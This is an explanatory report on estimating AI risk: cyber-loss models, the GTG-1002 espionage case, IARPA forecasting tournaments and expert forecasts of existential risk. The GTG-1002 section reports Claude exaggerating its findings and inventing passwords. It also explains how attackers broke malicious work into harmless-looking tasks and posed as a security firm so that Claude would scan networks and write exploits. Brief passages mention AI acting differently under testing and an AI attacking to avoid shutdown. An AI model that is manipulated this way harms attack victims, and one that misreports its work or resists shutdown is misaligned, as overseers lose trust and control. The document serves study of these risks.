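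### How the SaferAI model reaches a loss figure

Murray and colleagues wanted to estimate risk directly because a capability threshold doesn't show how much harm a model would do, or how much a safeguard would prevent. They began with combinations of attacker, target and method. They favoured attacks that had been common and removed unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. They kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to give attackers at least some help.

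For each scenario, the calculation has four inputs:

annual loss = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers first estimated these inputs for attackers who got no significant help from AI, using incident data, case studies and expert review. Such a baseline will become harder to establish as attackers adopt AI. Jackson and colleagues add that databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record what AI contributed to an attack.

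Next, the SaferAI team linked the inputs to two tests of AI hacking skill. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, with difficulty measured by the fastest human team's time. BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to find them. The estimators judged how each input would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks of a given difficulty. Neither test measures skill at deceiving people, so the estimates for phishing rely on a speculative inference from coding skill.

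Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates with ranges for one scenario, in two rounds, using a version of the elicitation protocol developed for IARPA. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because probabilities cannot exceed 100 percent. They also disagreed more as the test tasks became harder, which is a problem for a model meant to forecast the effects of more capable AI.

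To cover more scenarios, the team asked language models to play the part of experts. The models' probabilities were close to those from human experts, but for quantities the models often predicted less uplift and gave narrower ranges. Narrow ranges from similar models are weak evidence of accuracy, since the models may share errors.

A computer then draws a value for each input from an expert's range, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. Pooling the results for all the experts gives a spread of possible annual losses in dollars. The spread includes both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement between experts. More draws make the spread smoother but add no evidence about attackers.

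The AI systems available during the study increased the estimated loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The team had selected scenarios where it expected AI to help, so this proportion can't be generalised to all kinds of cyberattack. AI did not consistently favour low-skill or high-skill attackers, and all four inputs contributed to the increase in different scenarios. AI helped attackers most with getting into a network, running malicious code and doing the final damage.

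Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures at this stage. They published the figures so that critics could identify which numbers they reject.

### A worked example

In an invented example, 20 groups might attack a country's power companies. Each group makes an attempt every two years, 2 percent of attempts succeed, and each success does $500 million of harm.

20 × 0.5 × 0.02 × $500 million = $100 million a year

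This is an average, and with ten attempts a year, about four years in five would pass without a successful attack. Suppose AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 5 percent.

20 × 1 × 0.05 × $500 million = $500 million a year

The higher success rate alone would raise the annual loss to $250 million, compared with $200 million for the extra attempts alone. The success rate is also very difficult to measure. Even if all 20 attempts failed in the first year with AI, the rate could still have risen. That result has about a 67 percent chance if the true rate is 2 percent and a 36 percent chance if it is 5 percent, so it favours the lower rate by less than two to one. Defenders would probably also miss some failed attempts, which would leave the analyst without a reliable count of attempts.

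The next table gives each input a range that the analyst thinks has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value. The last column shows how much each input contributes to the uncertainty about the annual loss.

| Input with AI | Central estimate | 90% range | Share of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 20 | 13 to 30 | 4% |
| Attempts per actor per year | 1 | 0.5 to 2 | 13% |
| Chance of success | 5% | 1.25% to 20% | 51% |
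| Harm per success | $500 million | $167 million to $1.5 billion | 32% |

If the errors are independent and each input is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low, the 90 percent range for the annual loss is about $70 million to $3.5 billion. The average is around $1 billion, twice the central estimate, because the worst combinations of inputs produce very large losses.

Jackson and colleagues, who include some of the SaferAI researchers, report that most current models assume their inputs are independent and that this assumption is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that makes attacks more likely to succeed would probably also encourage more people to try. If all four inputs were too high or too low together, the range in the example would widen to between $14 million and $18 billion. Estimating the links between inputs is laborious because the number of pairs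 grows quickly, from 10 with five inputs to 45 with ten.

Comparing the scenarios with and without AI is more reliable than using either total. Both scenarios have the same number of actors and the same harm per successful attempt, so errors in those estimates cancel out, and the fivefold increase depends only on the changes in attempts and success rate. This is a good reason to pay more attention to the SaferAI study's comparisons than to its dollar figures, although errors in the success rate, which has the weakest evidence, do not cancel out.

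### How Anthropic attributed an attack to China

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and describes it as sponsored by the Chinese state.

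The hackers chose the targets. Claude mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data it took. The hackers had divided the work into tasks that each looked harmless, and persuaded Claude that it was helping a legitimate security firm test defences. They still had to approve the main steps, including the move from scouting to attack. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

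To attribute such an attack, an investigator has to connect the accounts and computers to the people who used them, and those people to whoever gave the orders. In its November publication, Anthropic named a state but did not explain how it had made these connections. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, gave some of the explanation in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Logan Graham, who leads its Frontier Red Team, added more in testimony to Congress that December, published in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

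| Evidence Anthropic described | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical traces in the network that hid the hackers, and overlaps with earlier Chinese state operations | The same group, or one with the same suppliers | Separate groups can rent or copy the same tools |
| Targets that match the known interests of Chinese intelligence | A state wanted the information | Banks and technology firms attract many spies and criminals |
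| Office hours, with lunch breaks and free weekends | Salaried staff in China's time zone | Private firms keep office hours, and other countries share the time zone |
| No activity on Chinese holidays | Staff based in China | An impostor could copy the pattern |

The hours and holidays suggest where the hackers worked, but they reveal little about who employed them. The infrastructure could be much stronger evidence of state sponsorship, but Anthropic has not published the details outsiders would need to judge it. Klein told CyberScoop that there was further evidence he could not disclose.

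Anthropic had "high confidence" in its attribution but gave no probability. MITRE has matched the campaign to more than 20 of its catalogued techniques and describes the group as a "likely China nexus" actor. That is a weaker claim, because a group can have a connection to China without working for its government. MITRE's entry closely follows Anthropic's account, so it isn't independent confirmation.

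When SC Media examined the claim, no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed it. China denied involvement, according to The Express Tribune. The denial is very weak evidence, since China would probably have denied the attack whether or not it was responsible.

Outside analysts objected most to the lack of indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers, that defenders can search for on their own systems. Toby Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, contrasted the omission with a recent advisory on Chinese hacking from the US cyber defence agency CISA and its foreign partners, which had included detailed indicators. A security consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* complained that Anthropic had also given no hint of how it made the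 attribution.

Klein replied that the company had shared indicators privately with organisations that had information-sharing agreements with it. That would help those organisations protect themselves, but other victims could not check whether the same group had attacked them, and most independent researchers could not test the link to China. The attribution was already influencing politics, since members of Congress at Graham's hearing cited the attack as a reason not to sell China advanced chips.

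Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, questioned whether the behaviour fitted an ordinary espionage group. She told CyberScoop that Chinese state hackers could have used private models instead of a closely monitored American product. She suggested that they wanted Anthropic to catch them, so that Washington would know what they could do. The difficulty is that this explanation lets an analyst count both secrecy and carelessness as signs of a state. Graham offered the simpler explanation that the hackers probably chose Claude because it was good at the work.

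Critics also disputed how much Claude had helped. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said the techniques were all off the shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, asked which tasks AI had accelerated and which could have been done just as well with standard tools. Anthropic also corrected its announcement the next day. The announcement had claimed thousands of requests per second, but the rate was often several per second.

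Anthropic estimated that one operator with Claude had done the work of a ten-person team. If so, AI could let a small group carry out an operation that once needed a higher-tier attacker. But Klein said the hardest part was building the software that directed Claude, which people had to do. The campaign is therefore better evidence that AI helps skilled, well-funded groups than that it helps amateurs, although Anthropic suggested that less experienced groups could now attempt similar attacks.

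The campaign also does not provide the success rate missing from a risk model. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that meant four out of 30 targets, the rate would be 13 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 31 percent. Estimating uplift would also require knowing how often the same hackers would have succeeded against the same targets without Claude.

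### Harms without an adversary

Models of hostile actors do not help with accidents, which involve no intent. If an AI system recommends the wrong dose of a drug, a profile of spies and criminals will not help the hospital find the fault, and deterrence is useless because nobody planned the harm. The hospital needs to know how often the system makes such errors and whether staff catch them. It can measure both more easily than it could predict an enemy's next move.

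Other harms result from the combined actions of many parties. Suppose 300 lenders use similar AI models, and each model is slightly too likely to reject people from poor districts. Together they could shut many people out of credit, although no lender intended it and no individual decision looks like an attack. An analyst could not sensibly enter values for "number of actors" or "attempts per year" in the SaferAI formula. Jackson and colleagues explicitly exclude algorithmic bias and lost jobs from their study, which focuses on catastrophic misuse and some forms of loss of control.

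Models of hostile actors seem to fit loss of control better, because an AI system might act against people's wishes and hide what it is doing. But analysts infer a government's aims from its history, budgets, speeches and interests, which usually change slowly, whereas a new AI model has a short record and its predecessor's behaviour may be a poor guide to its own. It may also behave differently under different instructions or when it can tell it is being tested. Jackson and colleagues point out that existing cybersecurity frameworks assume human attackers with fairly stable characteristics and do not account for AI systems acting as attackers.

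Claude's conduct in the GTG-1002 campaign shows how comparing AI models to humans can mislead. Claude frequently exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented passwords that did not work. If a human spy did this, superiors might suspect fraud or a double agent. Anthropic attributed this behavior to hallucination, a common error in which a model produces false information.

Attribution also does not establish intent. Investigators traced the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents, but that did not mean OpenAI had wanted it. Some researchers treat AI systems as possible insider threats, which lets developers restrict and monitor the systems' access without first working out their motives.

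Another approach starts from the AI system instead of an enemy. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues in which assessors examine a system's capabilities, knowledge and access, along with the parts of society it could affect. The assessors trace paths to harm forwards and backwards, much as engineers do with event trees and fault trees. They also consider harms that could result from the system's incompetence as well as from its high capability. For an AI system that runs a water plant, they might examine whether it could override safety limits and whether it could fail to notice a broken sensor.

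## How the IARPA forecasting tournaments worked

Loss models, fault trees and warning thresholds all need probabilities, and for most AI risks people have to estimate these by judgment. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA held a forecasting tournament under its Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) research programme to find out which ways of collecting and combining people's judgments are most accurate.

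The lead contractors of the five competing teams were the University of California at Berkeley, George Mason University, Draper Laboratory, Applied Research Associates and Jacobs, according to IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation*. Each team recruited its own forecasters and decided how to question them and combine their answers. Draper, for example, planned software that would give most weight to people with the best record in a particular field, such as economics. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project.

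The teams forecast about 100 social, economic and political events a year and sent their probabilities to an independent evaluator every day, according to *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study. The intelligence agencies chose the questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Other questions were whether Syrian rebels would gain control of Aleppo and whether Kim Jong Un would resign before April 2013, the Los Angeles Times (2012) reported. In the first two years, questions stayed open for an average of 102 days and a maximum of 418, according to *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014).

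IARPA wanted a team to beat the simple average of a control group by more than 50 percent. The government case study reports that the Good Judgment Project's margin was about 70 percent, more than the improvement of the other four teams combined. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports a margin of 60 percent over the average of forecasters who worked alone without training, and 40 percent over the other teams. These percentages are reductions in error, so if the control group's Brier score were 0.30, a team that improved on it by 60 percent would score 0.12.

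Part of the Good Judgment Project's margin probably came from having more motivated forecasters. Four of the five teams had trouble finding and keeping enough forecasters, because the work took about an hour a week. Many of the project's volunteers put in dozens of hours a week for a couple of hundred dollars a year.

### What the Brier score rewards

For a set of N yes-or-no questions, the score is:

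Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who says 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Mellers and colleagues also add the squared error for the opposite outcome, which doubles every score. On their scale, 0 is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.5.

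The score gives people a reason to be honest. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecaster who says p can expect this score on the single-outcome scale:

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part depends only on how uncertain the event is, so no forecaster can reduce it. The second part is zero when the forecaster states the true chance, so exaggerating or hedging can only make the expected score worse.

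A good score requires both calibration and resolution, which is the ability to tell events that will happen from those that will not. If 30 percent of the events in a tournament happen, a forecaster who says 30 percent every time is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution. Mellers and colleagues found that resolution accounted for much of the superforecasters' advantage.

Sound reasoning can still produce a terrible score on a single question, so only a long run of questions can separate skill from luck. In September 2011, IARPA asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20 percent, roughly how often such clashes had occurred in past four-month periods, and sensibly lowered their forecasts as time passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South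 Korean coast guard officer to death, which made the answer yes. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 1.31.

### What each ingredient added

The Good Judgment Project's results are unusually informative because it ran experiments on its own forecasters, assigning them at random to different conditions.

Some forecasters took a training module of about 45 minutes that taught them to begin with a reference class, a set of similar past cases. To estimate the chance that a president will fall within six months, for example, a forecaster would first find out how often presidents in similar trouble had fallen that quickly. The module also covered averaging several estimates and avoiding overconfidence. Training improved accuracy by about 10 percent, and the benefit lasted for the whole forecasting year.

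Working in teams improved accuracy by roughly another 10 percent. Members shared news articles and criticised each other's reasons on a website. In the first year, teams did better than people who worked alone but could see the distribution of everyone else's forecasts, which suggests that discussion helped beyond showing members what others had forecast. However, the teams also received extra instruction in working together, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of discussion.

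After the first year, the project put the top 2 percent of its forecasters, 60 people, in five teams of 12. In their first year together, these superforecasters beat the accuracy target that IARPA had set for the fourth year. The table gives average scores for that year on the 0 to 2 scale, for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Second-year forecasters | First week of question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
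|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained people working alone were in the last week. Training made little difference to people in teams, except midway through a question. But forecasters chose which questions to answer, so small differences in the table may partly reflect those choices. Mellers and colleagues adjusted for this in their main analysis and still found benefits from training, teams and selecting top forecasters.

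*Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that the top 2 percent of forecasters kept their scores from one year to the next, two years running. If they had simply been lucky, their scores should have slipped back towards the average. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which covers 743 people and more than 150,000 forecasts, reports that the more accurate forecasters also tended to have higher cognitive ability, more political knowledge and more open minds.

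It is hard to say how much of the superforecasters' lead came from talent. They updated their forecasts far more often, making an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. They also had better teammates and the flattering title of "superforecaster". Nobody randomly assigned these advantages to average forecasters, and Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how well ordinary forecasters would have done with the same encouragement.

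### Combining the forecasts

The largest measured gain, about 35 percent over a simple average, came from the way the project combined people's forecasts.

Even a simple average of forecasts is hard to beat. Matheny explained to Statecraft that each judgment can be treated as the truth plus a random error and a systematic bias. Averaging cancels much of the random error, and if the forecasters have different sources and ways of thinking, it cancels some of the bias too. In IARPA's tournaments, picking the best forecaster did not work well, even when the researchers picked a different person for each field.

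The Good Judgment Project improved on the simple average by giving more weight to people with better records and to more recent forecasts. It then moved the combined forecast away from 50 percent, a step called extremizing. A common formula for this is:

new probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

When a is 1, the average forecast stays the same. When a is 2, an average of 0.70 becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. In the government case study's example, an average of 70 percent rises to 90 percent, which would require an a of about 2.6.

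Moving the average forecast further from 50 percent makes sense when forecasters have different information. Suppose two forecasters both start at even odds on a coup. One learns that army units have moved into the capital, and the other learns that the president has sent his family abroad. If each fact on its own makes the odds 7 to 3, both forecasters say 70 percent, and the average is also 70 percent. Someone who knew both facts, and thought them independent, would multiply the odds to get 49 to 9, which is 84 percent.

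If both forecasters had read the same fact in the same newspaper, 70 percent would be the right forecast, and extremizing would make it worse. The best value of a therefore depends on how much evidence the forecasters share, and researchers have to estimate that value from questions that have already closed. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, write that such algorithms have generally not made superforecasters much more accurate. This may be because the superforecasters had already pooled their evidence in their teams.

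### Why rare events defeat the score

Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.1 percent and a forecaster says 1 percent. The estimate is ten times too high, but the average penalty on each question is tiny:

(0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081

A forecaster who says 30 percent when the true chance is 40 percent loses 0.01, more than 120 times as much as one who says 1 in 100 when the true chance is 1 in 1,000. Forecasters who want to climb the leaderboard therefore gain more by working on ordinary questions. Deciding between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 would barely improve their scores, even if a government's spending on prevention depended on the answer.

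Luck can also reverse the ranking. A forecaster who correctly says 0.1 percent gains 0.000099 on a rival who says 1 percent each time the event fails to happen, and loses about 0.018 if it does happen. One occurrence therefore cancels the lead from about 180 uneventful questions. Over 100 such questions, there is a nearly 10 percent chance that at least one event happens and the worse forecaster scores better.

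The logarithmic score would help a little, though no scoring rule can make up for events that have not happened. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and it penalizes extreme overconfidence more heavily than the Brier score does. Under this rule, the expected penalty for saying 30 percent when the true probability is 40 percent is only about three times the penalty for saying 1 percent when it is 0.1 percent. Mellers and colleagues checked their findings with the logarithmic score and got the same main results.

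The tournament data give another reason for caution about probabilities at the ends of the scale. Forecasters were generally well calibrated, but they did worst when they claimed to be certain. When they gave an outcome a 100 percent chance during the first fifth of the period a question was open, they were right only about 70 percent of the time.

Extremizing is especially risky for estimates of rare events such as an AI catastrophe. With the exponent a set to 2, an average forecast of 1 percent becomes about 0.01 percent, or 1 in 10,000. A researcher who applied an exponent fitted to questions about elections and oil prices could cut an estimate of AI catastrophe a hundredfold without any evidence that the correction works for such events. If the original 1 percent had been right, this error would worsen the Brier score by only about 0.0001 on average.

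### Did superforecasters beat analysts with secrets?

Superforecasters owe part of their reputation to the claim that they beat intelligence analysts with access to secret information by about 30 percent. If that were true, it would be some reason to trust them over AI specialists who have seen unreleased models.

The claim originated in a *Washington Post* article by David Ignatius on 1 November 2013. Ignatius, citing a participant in the project, wrote that the top forecasters had performed about 30 percent better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts. Good Judgment's staff do not know what data he had seen.

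The closest public comparison is a study led by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager. It used the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which the agencies had opened on their classified network in 2010. Analysts used points instead of money to trade shares that paid out if an event happened, so a share priced at 60 percent of its payout meant a 60 percent chance. The market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022).

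The Good Judgment Project's best method was 34.7 percent more accurate than the intelligence agencies' prediction market on 139 questions between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler point out that fewer than a fifth of the questions had closed when Ignatius's article appeared, so he cannot have relied on that result.

Goldstein's result is impressive, but it does not support the popular claim. The winning forecasts came from ordinary forecasters as well as superforecasters, and the project's algorithm had processed them, whereas the analysts' forecasts were raw market prices. The government case study concluded that surveys combined with such algorithms do better than prediction markets. The algorithm may therefore account for some of the 34.7 percent gap, and the analysts might have closed much of it if they had been surveyed and their answers combined in the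 same way.

Leech and Yagudin (2022) reviewed the wider evidence in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*. They found strong evidence that superforecasters beat the general public and simple models, but surprisingly little evidence that superforecasters beat experts in the experts' own fields. They concluded that superforecasters have not been shown to outperform analysts with classified information.

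Analysts also don't normally work through a prediction market. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, tried to compare the market with ordinary intelligence reports. They took 99 forecasts from 41 well-regarded reports and posted them on the market as questions. Because the reports stated their forecasts in words rather than numbers, five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability each forecast implied. The market's probabilities were closer to the truth by an average of 11.4 percentage points.

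However, each reader had first given a personal forecast on the same question, which may have influenced how they interpreted the reports. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, reanalysed the data and found a correlation of 0.52 between the readers' own forecasts and the ones they attributed to the reports.

| Forecasts | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
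| Agencies' prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts before reading the reports | 0.194 |
| Forecasts the readers attributed to the reports | 0.252 |

Five analysts working alone were about as accurate as a market with thousands of members. The reports may have been less accurate than both, or the readers may have lost accuracy when they turned vague prose into numbers. Mandel concluded that the study neither confirms nor rules out a benefit from the market.

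He proposed giving the same questions to the market and to analysts who use conventional methods. To test the claim about secrets, an agency would also need to give cleared analysts and superforecasters the same survey and process their answers with the same algorithm. The main differences left would be the people and what they were allowed to read.

### The IDEA protocol for small groups

The Good Judgment Project needed thousands of forecasters and a long series of scored questions. An organisation assessing AI risk is more likely to have a dozen specialists and no record of their accuracy. Another ACE team produced a procedure that suits such a group, the IDEA protocol. The letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

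1. Each expert investigates the question alone and privately gives a lowest, highest and best estimate.
2. A facilitator shows everyone the anonymous answers, and the group discusses the reasons for the differences.
3. Each expert privately gives a second estimate. Nobody has to agree with the others.
4. The facilitator combines the second estimates, usually by taking a simple average.

Suppose five experts put the chance that an AI-assisted attack will shut down a power company within a year at 5, 10, 10, 20 and 60 percent. In the discussion, the expert who said 60 learns that the others were not counting attacks on the company's website. The experts then estimate again, giving 5, 10, 10, 15 and 20 percent, and the average falls from 21 to 12 percent. The discussion removes a misunderstanding that averaging alone would have left in the result.

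Discussion can also spread a mistake if one confident person persuades everyone else. The private second round makes it easier to resist that person, but the mistake can still spread. By then the experts will have shared their evidence, which weakens the case for extremizing their average.

The SaferAI researchers used a version of this procedure for their cyber-risk model. The Good Judgment Project's experiments support the idea that discussion helps, but the project's forecasters soon learned how accurate they had been. Experts who estimate the damage from future AI systems may not learn this for years, if ever.

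### How far the agencies adopted the methods

One of the 25 national security professionals whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed said that only about 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had cited the agencies' prediction market in ten years. None of the 25 knew of any attempt to include results from surveys like Good Judgment's in a finished report, although the agencies did circulate Good Judgment's training module. The National Intelligence Council took over the market and then handed it back to IARPA, whose job is research rather than running a permanent service, and the funding ran out in 2020.

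Samotin and colleagues asked interviewees, who could give several reasons, what had hindered use of the forecasting tools. Sixty percent described bureaucratic politics, such as the lack of any office responsible for the tools. Some thought middle managers feared a public record of their mistakes. Fifty-six percent mentioned a lack of interest among decision-makers, and 48 percent said people did not know how accurate the forecasts were. One analyst who had ignored the market told the researchers, "I truly did not know it was valuable at all." Only 8 percent cited difficulty using the tools.

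The researchers mostly interviewed their own contacts and people already linked to forecasting projects, so the percentages may not hold across the agencies. But other insiders describe similar resistance. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman write in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* that many in the intelligence community would rather have colleagues critique an analysis than measure its accuracy. At a conference in June 2026, Tetlock said that high-status experts have little to gain from explicit numbers because the best they can do is tie (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026).

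Some of the indifference may have been reasonable. One interviewee argued that important decisions seldom depend on whether a chance is 20 or 40 percent, and another complained that forecasters ask what they can measure instead of what officials need to know. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute similarly urged researchers at the June conference to start from the questions policymakers care about.

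Sixty percent of the interviewees wanted to require analysts to mention relevant crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Others expected analysts to treat this requirement as a formality. Many thought having a senior official ask for the forecasts would help more.

Much of the American work has since moved outside the agencies. In 2024, RAND and the company Cultivate Labs turned INFER, an existing public forecasting platform, into one that serves intelligence analysts and other officials, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024). The initiative has also worked with the forecasting site Metaculus on a five-step method, *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, that brings together subject experts, forecasters and the people who will use the results. Participants first look for drivers of change that are both important and uncertain,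 because forecasts about those would be most informative. One example is how AI will change now that companies sell agents as desktop products.

*Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, May 2026), a RAND paper for US government analysts, proposes adding forecasting to the structured techniques that agencies already use, such as scenario planning and red teaming (in which people play the opponent). For instance, an analyst who has written a scenario about an AI-enabled attack could ask a crowd how likely each early sign of the attack is to appear by a given date.

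Clearer questions and numerical answers are the least threatening part of what IARPA tested, and analysts may find them easier to accept than a contest that ranks them against outsiders. But unless an agency also scores the answers and publishes the results internally, its managers still won't know which analysts or methods to trust.

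## What forecasting tournaments have found about AI

IARPA's tournament questions closed within about a year, and most were about politics and economics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, asked superforecasters and specialists about the rest of the century, including the chance that AI would wipe out humanity. Tetlock's research team ran the contest, later known as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October. In their call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers asked for explanations good enough to change other people's minds.

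### Who took part and what earned them money

The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Thirty-two of the experts worked on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks and 9 on climate, and the other 15 studied long-term threats in general. The experts were volunteers, so they are not a representative sample of their fields. About 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI.

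Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the four stages to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*:

1. Each person forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and everyone could revise.
3. The organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other.
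4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise again.

The institute set money aside to reward accuracy later on questions that would close by 2024 or 2030. Because nobody would wait until 2100 for a bonus, it used reciprocal scoring for the longest questions, in which people also predict what the other superforecasters and experts will say and earn more for closer predictions. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash.

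Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for agreeing with a group that may be wrong. The institute had some evidence that it works from an experiment with 1,500 members of the public. A third gave unpaid forecasts on short-term questions, a third were paid for accuracy, and a third were paid for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both beat the unpaid one. But the experiment used questions that superforecasters are known to be good at. If superforecasters share an error about AI, reciprocal scoring rewards people for repeating it. Karger and his colleagues mostly reported the direct forecasts instead.

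### How far apart the estimates were

In the tournament, a catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the population to below 5,000. These are the median forecasts for AI that Hadshar published with the institute.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
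| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. For extinction by 2030, the superforecasters put the probability at one in a million, and the experts' estimate is 200 times as high.

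AI experts and superforecasters seem to disagree mostly about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and less about whether a catastrophe would end in extinction. Dividing each group's median extinction forecast for 2100 by its median catastrophe forecast suggests that AI experts expect about a quarter of AI catastrophes to end in extinction, and superforecasters a little under a fifth. These fractions are rough because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.

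The specialists and superforecasters gave nearly the same probability, about 0.004 percent, to extinction from natural causes such as an asteroid strike, for which records go back millions of years. The specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about risks that have no such record.

The superforecasters did not dismiss the risk from AI. They thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. When the institute asked how participants would spend an extra $10,000 on preventing such disasters, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear risk first in only one version of the question, where they had to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of the risks.

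### How little the debate changed

Before any debate, the AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 6 percent and the superforecasters' was 0.5 percent. By the end, these had fallen to 3 percent and 0.38 percent. The gap shrank from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times.

Karger hesitated to attribute even that much to persuasion. AI safety was getting more attention in the news, which may have reassured the experts. The usual test of statistical significance also assumes that people forecast independently, which teammates do not. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues concluded in their peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), that neither side had materially moved the other.

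Some of the arguments were poor. Karger recalled experts who based their forecasts on the estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and superforecasters who replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. In more substantive exchanges, sceptics pointed out that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI system would have little reason to hunt them down. Worried participants answered that a system might attack first to stop people from switching it off, or might use up resources that people need to live.

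Fatigue probably played a part too. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters, and some participants later wrote that they had run out of energy by the time the two groups met. Participants also argued mostly in written comments, often hours or days apart.

Karger and colleagues suggest that another reason is people's tendency to look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when nobody will be able to prove them wrong for decades. They point out that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was. This pattern fits the explanation, but it would also fit a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only after it has become much more capable.

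### The study of why they disagree

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again, giving much more guidance to 22 people chosen because they disagreed. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other 11 were experts worried about AI. Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended them. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking by video. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical worried expert 31.

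Sceptics and worried experts estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the worried experts' fell from 25 to 20 percent. Three of the six worried experts who lowered their estimates said they did so because officials and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, not because of their opponents' arguments.

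The researchers found moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides had simply misunderstood each other, since each side could summarise the other's case well.

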